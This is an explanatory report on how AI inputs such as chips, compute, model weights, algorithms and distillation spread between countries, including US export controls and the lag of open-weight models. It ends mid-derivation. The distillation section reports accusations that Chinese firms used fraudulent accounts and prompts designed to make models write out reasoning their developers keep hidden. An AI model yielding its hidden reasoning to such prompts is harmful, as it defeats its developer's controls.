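# Which inputs to advanced AI spread between countries and which stay concentrated

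## What the inputs are and why some can be copied while others must be built

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence need specialised chips, buildings that can house hundreds of thousands of them, electricity, training methods, data, and people who can make all of it work together. Running the finished model also requires chips and electricity. Some of these inputs can be copied to another country within hours, while others take years to build there. Governments care about the difference because the United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China and a number of other countries, while some developers publish finished models that people in those countries can download for free. How much a country can do with those models depends on which of the other inputs it can obtain.

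### From the chip factory to the user

The supply chain for Trainium2, an AI chip designed by Amazon, shows where each input comes in. The chip's largest user by far is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Design alone takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS, and designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people.

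Amazon, Nvidia and Google all rely on TSMC to make their chips. TSMC is a contract manufacturer that fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI computing, describes what TSMC needs from other companies. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package.

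The supply chain extends further back, to refined minerals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the chain, measures every layer on one index of concentration and finds that concentration rises from the finished model back towards the raw materials. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the same chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, so any short list of inputs is coarse.

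The packaged chips go to a data centre, where technicians wire them into a cluster, a set of chips that can work together on one job. You et al. expected Amazon to have a million Trainium2 chips running at New Carlisle, Indiana, by January 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, making it the largest known at the time. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. This stage requires large amounts of electricity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously, and the whole building draws roughly twice as much as its chips.

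The developer trains the model on this cluster. During training, a program feeds the model data, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Algorithms, the methods for designing and training a model, determine how much capability a given amount of computing produces. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example, since *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that its inventors used about as much data and computing as earlier researchers had. Staff matter too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe large-scale training as a hard engineering problem that needs talented researchers, so owning the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. Some of what those researchers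 know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down.

Training ends with a file of weights. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. It does not change the weights, and each use takes far less computing than training did. But models are used so often that, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, most AI computing already went to inference in 2024.

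Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to its models. Customers send questions to a data centre and receive answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, though it may keep the training data and code secret. Anyone can then run the model without asking permission, but they have to find their own hardware.

### Counting compute

Compute means computing power devoted to AI. It can be measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Because chips differ widely, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about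 2.3 million H100e. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, so the million planned for New Carlisle equal about 670,000 H100e.

These figures are nominal, and Epoch AI itself calls the measure an "imperfect proxy". For example, H100e counts the H100 and the H200, a later Nvidia chip, as equal. The two have the same processor die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory where the H100 has five, and IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the H200 runs models better as a result.

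H100e measures only arithmetic, and what it omits is large enough to change trends. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the speed and cost of inference from four limits: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (delay). Software also matters, which is why the *AI inference* explainer from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, recommends testing the complete system that serves a model.

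So H100e overstates the usable computing power of a country whose chips have slow memory, weak connections or immature software. The underlying counts are also estimates. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and the database counts chips on delivery, which may be some time before they are used. H100e is precise enough to show a tenfold gap between two countries, but not a 20% gap.

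### Four properties that decide whether an input spreads

Whether an input spreads depends on how much it costs to copy, whether one party's use leaves less for others, whether it is tied to a place, and how long an outsider would need to reproduce it.

A file of a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte, and a one-gigabit connection can carry it to any country in a little over two hours. Downloading copies the file, so a download in one country takes nothing away from users in another. No customs officer sees it cross the border. Anyone else with the link can reproduce the file in the time it takes to download, and the publisher cannot take it back. Pilz and colleagues describe releasing weights as "irreversible proliferation".

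Outsiders can copy a model's weights only after someone has published or stolen them. While a developer keeps its weights secret, everyone else has to train their own model, and open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months. Running a copied model also takes hardware: an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of them.

Unlike inputs that can be copied, each new chip factory has to be built. TSMC already has the designs, recipes and experienced engineers, but it still has to put up new buildings in Arizona, Japan and Germany and fill them with machines, including an ASML lithography tool that weighs 165 tons. Production capacity used for one customer is unavailable to others. In 2025, demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles, because they and AI chipmakers buy from the same few suppliers.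 A factory also stays in one place, subject to the laws of the country where it is built.

IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists what a newcomer needs. Explicit knowledge is the easiest part to get, since a firm can license it, work it out from finished products or steal it. The newcomer also needs equipment and materials that are hard to produce, and a large staff with the know-how to run a plant. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has been trying to assemble these inputs under US restrictions, but You and colleagues note that until recently it still depended on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory.

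Most inputs are harder to spread than a file but easier to spread than a factory. A finished chip fits in a suitcase, but it can only be in one data centre at a time. A researcher who changes employers takes methods and judgement along, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law do little to stop this. The old employer loses the researcher but keeps whatever colleagues also knew. A computing cluster cannot be moved, but a company in another country can rent time on it over an ordinary internet connection.

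"Tied to a place" is also ambiguous, because a firm and its work may be in different countries. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. They link Vietnam to one position through its firms and four through its territory. They add that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

### Who the excluded states are

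An excluded state is one that a law or agreement bars from buying the most advanced AI chips, or from building or using frontier models (the most capable models of the day). Today these laws are mainly US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the details many times.

The latest version took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US agency that runs export controls, targets companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or "Country Group D:5". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. These companies already needed a licence to receive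 the chips. Now a data centre in a third country also needs a licence if its chips will supply these companies with a significant volume of computing remotely. The agency decides those applications case by case and can approve some of them. The new requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The same rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The stated reason is the risk that chips sold there will be diverted to buyers barred by law, so these countries are better thought of as supervised than excluded.

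Proposed international agreements to limit frontier AI to certain countries would add more states to the list. The closest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and put controls on certain model weights. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it and removes the separate export-control category for model weights, which are easy to copy. American controls still apply to chips, which are hard to copy.

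Many more countries lack frontier AI even though no law bars them from having it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a division into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. According to the paper, data centres in most countries lack the processors even for advanced inference, so users there must either run a limited model on ordinary servers or send their data abroad. A poor country in this position can face the same shortage as an excluded state. Money or aid could end the poor country's shortage, but the excluded state's could end only through a change in the law, evasion or domestic production.

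If every input spread the way published weights do, restrictions would have no practical effect, because a company under embargo would copy what it could not buy. If no input spread, a ban on chips would hold a country roughly where it stood on the day of the ban. When some inputs spread and others don't, a restriction works only to the extent that the task requires the inputs that don't spread, and perhaps only for a while. Pilz and colleagues argue for government oversight of the largest buyers of compute, but they claim only that it addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

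### Reaching a level and drawing level

"Catching up" can mean that an excluded state reaches a given level of capability, such as writing working software as well as last year's best model. It can also mean parity with the leaders at the same date. A state can match the previous year's best model every year without ever reaching parity.

Pilz and colleagues give the reason in a small model. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations, where $f_h$ stands for the price of hardware, and algorithms $f_a$ turn those operations into performance:

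$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed level of performance costs less to reach. This is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But a fixed budget also buys more performance than before, which is called the performance effect, and this benefits the biggest spenders too. By the time smaller investors reach the old frontier, larger ones have moved past it.

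The result assumes that everyone shares equally in the improvements, which is false. Leaders widen the gap by keeping some of their algorithms secret, while developers who publish weights narrow it because recipients avoid the cost of training.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the use. On some tasks, there is little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now worth almost nothing, so a follower who reaches that level has effectively caught up. In direct competition, however, a small lead can bring a disproportionately large advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a trader whose model is as good as last year's best may still lose to one who has this year's best.

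## Model weights: how they spread and how far behind they are

A state that cannot train a frontier model may still get one, or a model with much of the same ability. Developers sometimes publish the weights. When they don't, engineers elsewhere can train their own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Theft is also possible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

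### Why a release is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model can close a customer's account, change the model overnight or withdraw it altogether. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses this control over the copies people have downloaded. It can delete the file from Hugging Face, a website where developers post weights, but the downloaded copies remain and run without an internet connection. Users can also retrain their copies and pass them on under another name. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the courts of an excluded state have little reason to enforce it for a foreign firm.

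Anyone who downloads a model's weights therefore keeps that level of capability permanently, but gets nothing better until someone publishes the weights of a stronger model. The lag measures how far the best downloadable model is behind the best one on sale.

### How long the lag is

The lag of open-weight models is usually measured by taking the best one and counting back to the day a closed model first scored as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368. Among earlier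 flagships, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days.

Epoch AI uses its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) explains the statistics. Each model has a single capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The predicted score of the model on the benchmark is

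$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark with a steep slope sharply separates models of similar capability. A program finds the capability, difficulty and slope values that best reproduce all the known scores, so the index can rank models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average 3.5 months behind closed ones in the period up to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level of capability, ignoring differences too small to be statistically significant. Individual cases varied much more widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, while Llama 3.1 405B was for a time level with the best closed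 model.

Epoch AI estimated the lag again for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that it was four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the method changed and four months falls inside the earlier interval. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher before it counts as having caught up makes a bigger difference, raising the lag from four months to six.

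The lag is even longer on tests whose questions developers cannot see. In 2026 researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They chose a series of scores on each benchmark, typically five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each score to when an open model did. Across about 110 of these intervals, open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. The data are flawed because developers reported many of the older scores themselves and several of the private tests are only partly private. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty setups can lower the scores and exaggerate the lag.

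### Why the measurements disagree

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by more than its general ability by training it on public questions or on practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Chinese labs have a motive to do this because they need good scores to win attention and brand recognition. The essay says this makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

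Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). People at SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

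Indexes also weight skills differently. On the Intelligence Index, also from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Raschka's figure on the Progress Index works out to about three months, and a preliminary ECI score put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 is strong at coding, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. How far a country lags therefore depends on what it wants the model for. In cyber skills, for instance, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

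Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a new best open model arrives every $T$ days and each one is $L$ days behind on arrival. The lag climbs from $L$ to $L+T$ before the next release brings it down again, and it averages

$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months an open model prompts new talk of a closing gap. If $T$ is that interval, 120 to 180 days, and the lag at release, $L$, is 64 days, the average lag is 124 to 154 days, or four to five months. A 64-day lag at release is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's average of four months, although the two figures come from different indexes and parts of the year.

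Researchers agree less on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. In the era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and in the latest one an open model took six months to match GPT-5.2. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

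### Models the leaders have not released

All these measurements count from a closed model's public release, but its developer has had the model for longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had access to the model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, and released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same capability, to the public in June. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, the public got a model of similar capability about 114 days later.

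It would be wrong to add the whole delay to the lag, because developers of open models also finish them some time before publishing:

$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

Chinese labs' delays are harder to establish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month. The correction is larger when a leading lab deliberately holds a model back, which Epoch AI notes sometimes happens for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

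*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended the ECI trends of July 2026 and projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, the best model known to exist, in March 2027. That would be eleven months after its announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The actual lag may be shorter, because by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1's predecessor had an ECI score within about a point of the estimate for Mythos Preview. But the Progress Index also gave Kimi K3 a shorter lag than the ECI did, so the two indexes may give different lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro as well.

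Besides having a head start, a leader can use its internal models during these months. Frontier labs use such models to generate training data for their next ones, as Interconnects describes, and can also use them for AI research. Outsiders can do neither until they have access to the model or one like it.

### The firms that decide whether to publish

The lag stays at a few months only because a small number of companies spend large sums training models and then release the weights for free. Meta's Llama models used to be the leading open models, but Lambert wrote in February 2026 that all the open models attracting attention over the previous year had come from China. American companies still publish weights, and their best open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the Progress Index, against 337 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

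Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how easily these companies switch between open and closed models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models protect privacy, receive more outside scrutiny for safety and let a wide community improve Meta's own technology. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu, a Chinese search company that had been committed to closed models, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

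Releasing weights for free can help a little-known company find users abroad. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A company with few chips probably also gives up less by publishing its weights, since it could not have served many paying customers itself. Chinese government policy also favours openness. According to Interconnects, President Xi Jinping committed the country to open source as a strategy in a July 2026 speech.

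A company can still keep its best model closed. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, the first time it had done so for its top "Max" line, according to a Korean forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, three months later and kept its weights closed. Alibaba plans to publish only smaller models of the new generation. It says Qwen4-Max beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If that holds up, other countries cannot download what is now the best Chinese programming model.

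The lag of open models differs from the lag of Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The average lag for open-weight models is shorter, probably because Meta published the best ones for part of that time.

If every company stopped publishing model weights, nobody would lose a model they already had, but the lag would grow by one day every day. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December 2026. If only the Chinese companies stopped publishing and American companies' open models stayed that far behind, an American company would publish a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, 175 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. Until then, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model, and the lag would rise from three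 months to nearly six. China would still have its own companies' closed models. A country that trains no models would have to wait for American companies to publish, and Meta's change of course is a reason to doubt that they would continue.

### Distillation and how much it helps

Through distillation, a model's abilities can spread to another country without its weights. Engineers give questions or tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, keep the good answers and train their own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many cases (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. A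 former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

Distillation is common everywhere and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA widened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies allegedly sent requests through fake accounts and resellers that removed identifying details, and used prompts designed to make a model write out reasoning that its developer keeps hidden.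 The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and said it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They objected to the scale and the targeting, but acknowledged that others distil too, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the charges as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Chinese officials had been milder in private. A US official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

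The same official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Other methods also contributed to that result, so it is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Small distilled models also perform much worse than the model they learn from. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored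 33.8%. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so even a several-fold saving would leave those two at a disadvantage.

The companies seem to have benefited unevenly, judging by the amounts of data they collected. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which Interconnects considers negligible for a large model. Moonshot and MiniMax together may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments), enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

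Distillation also helps more before reinforcement learning than during it. Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today*, explains that developers first use the teacher's answers to give the student a basic grasp of a new skill. The student then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, and the developer needs its own chips to generate them. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the teacher contributes a smaller share of the result.

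Lambert also doubts that the Chinese models already on the market were trained on outputs from the newest American models. The US agencies listed Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled for its Kimi line. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which left Moonshot little time to use it.

Others expect Chinese labs to cope without distilling American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says distillation is useful but not the primary driver of their progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. These are informed guesses, because a clean test would require American companies to cut off access completely. According to Interconnects, that is almost impossible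 while they sell their models to the public.

The more distillation matters, the more the followers depend on the leaders. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The leaders can prolong the wait by selling their best models only to selected customers, and the US agencies have suggested that the leaders secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. According to Interconnects, a Claude Sonnet model once ranked above the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well. But Anthropic had the chips and the methods to keep improving Sonnet. A follower needs both to get past the frontier, because a model trained on copied answers mostly learns what the leader's model can already do.

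## Published algorithms and the falling cost of training

Developers need methods as well as chips to train their own models, and methods are much easier to get because researchers publish many of them. Better methods make every level of performance cheaper to reach, so a state with a small cluster can now train models that only the largest companies could afford a few years ago. But those companies can use the same published methods, and they have more chips.

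### How an algorithmic advance spreads

An algorithmic advance is a change to a model's design or training that gets more performance out of the same compute. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into smaller parts, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, since the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to estimate that the design roughly halves the compute needed for a given result.

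Google researchers described a mixture-of-experts language model in a 2017 paper, which gave other laboratories the idea. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, a model of this kind, so outsiders had a working example to study. DeepSeek then explained in its technical reports how many experts its models had and how it kept the router from overusing a few of them. Finding settings like these by trial and error in a large model is expensive.

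Outsiders can also rediscover a method that its inventor keeps secret. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. Four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with a paper on its reinforcement learning method. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds this less mysterious if training becomes several times more efficient every year, especially if DeepSeek also relied on distillation. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek. Other ideas spread when researchers change employers.

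### What cheaper training does for leaders and followers

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, performance depends on the money invested, the price of hardware and the quality of algorithms:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach (the access effect), and a given investment buys better performance (the performance effect). GPT-3 is an example of the access effect. It cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

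In the simplest version of the model, every developer's budget stays constant. The largest investors can afford a new capability first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. If the capability appears abruptly once performance passes some threshold, the largest investors may have a monopoly on it until costs fall further.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today, that hardware and algorithms together become four times as efficient every year, and that a follower spends a steady $10 million on each model. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes

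$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 4} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

Meanwhile, the leader's spending grows 2.5-fold a year, from $1 billion to about $21 billion. Effective compute is the compute a developer buys, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Both developers get the same improvements, so the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of their spending. That ratio rises from 100 at the start to about 2,100 when the follower reaches the capability.

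Growth of 2.5-fold a year is not excessive, given that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Pilz and colleagues write that the largest companies may also get more compute for their money, because firms such as Google and Amazon design their own chips and can probably use them more cheaply than their customers can.

The leader's advantage from having 2,100 times as much effective compute depends on the task. Where performance has a ceiling, as it does in reading handwritten digits, the follower eventually catches up. The ceiling can be technical, when a model has already learned everything relevant in its training data. It can also be practical, as with a device that only has to understand a fixed list of spoken commands and so gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. Even after the follower catches up,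 the leader may keep its customers by building the model into products they already use.

A ceiling on model performance helps followers less in zero-sum competition. In financial trading, lawsuits and the contest for people's attention, the side with a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's growing advantage in compute will eventually buy it almost nothing. Their "meek" models are those of developers with small, fixed budgets. The argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls as training compute $C$ rises:

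$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No amount of training gets the loss below 1.7. The small exponent means that halving the part above this floor takes about 90 times as much compute. Now let shared progress in hardware and algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by $g$ each year, and let the leader's investment also grow by a factor $g_i$. If both developers start with compute $C_0$, the gap between their losses after $t$ years is

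$$\Delta L = A\left[(g^t C_0)^{-\alpha} - \left((g\,g_i)^t C_0\right)^{-\alpha}\right]$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are the 1070 and 0.155 of the scaling law. The gap first widens, because the leader improves faster. Later both terms approach zero and the gap closes. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, while the leader's investment grows 3.57-fold. The gap then peaks a little over three years after the small budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. An older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 puts the peak at about ten years.

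Applying the exponent of 0.155 to the illustrative leader and follower shows how this argument fits with that of Pilz and colleagues. The table gives loss above the floor, in units of the leader's starting loss.

| | Start | After 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effective compute, as a multiple of the follower's | 100 | 2,100 |
| Gap in loss | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Time by which the follower trails the leader | 2 years | 3.3 years |

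The gap in loss shrinks by a third while the ratio of compute grows 21-fold, from 100 to 2,100. But the follower falls further behind in time. The leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year (4 × 2.5), so the follower's lag increases from two years to 3.3 years.

*Meek Models* assumes that every developer benefits equally from new hardware and algorithms, that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and that loss is a good guide to usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic (machine-made) training data, which can teach a model skills that are not in human text. They also make an exception for adversarial settings, where a competitor looks for situations its opponent handles badly. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training since they wrote, so the assumption of a fixed body of text is now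 weaker.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed support in their own data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range quickly narrowed the gap with the best models overall. But that price is for running a model, not training it. When they used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or widening, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

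The short lag of open-weight models may look like better evidence, but it doesn't support the argument either. With the growth rates in *Meek Models*, a developer on a fixed budget falls almost six months further behind every year:

$$\frac{\ln g_i}{\ln (g\,g_i)} = \frac{\ln 3.57}{\ln(1.4 \times 2.8 \times 3.57)} \approx 0.48$$

Open models have not fallen behind nearly that fast. Epoch AI put their average lag at 3.5 months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, that the capability of the best models rises by a roughly constant amount each year. Scores on the index also rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. A follower can therefore keep a constant lag only if its effective compute grows as fast as the leader's.

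The companies behind the best open models must have raised their budgets, improved their methods or distilled stronger models, in some combination that outsiders can't measure. A state whose compute stays fixed should expect the models it trains to lag the leading models by a growing length of time, even if they score almost as well on tests with a maximum score.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel whose authors include all three authors of *Meek Models*, narrow the claim. Whether the gap closes depends on how one measures performance. They call a measure $P$ meek if, for any two growth rates $b > a > 1$,

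$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

Any measure with an upper limit qualifies, because both developers approach the same limit. Under mild conditions, an unbounded measure qualifies only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which itself grows extremely slowly.

Two measures of the same skill can therefore point in opposite directions. Suppose an agent has to complete $n$ steps in a row and fails at each with probability $\varepsilon$. The longest task it can finish with probability $q$ is about

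$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

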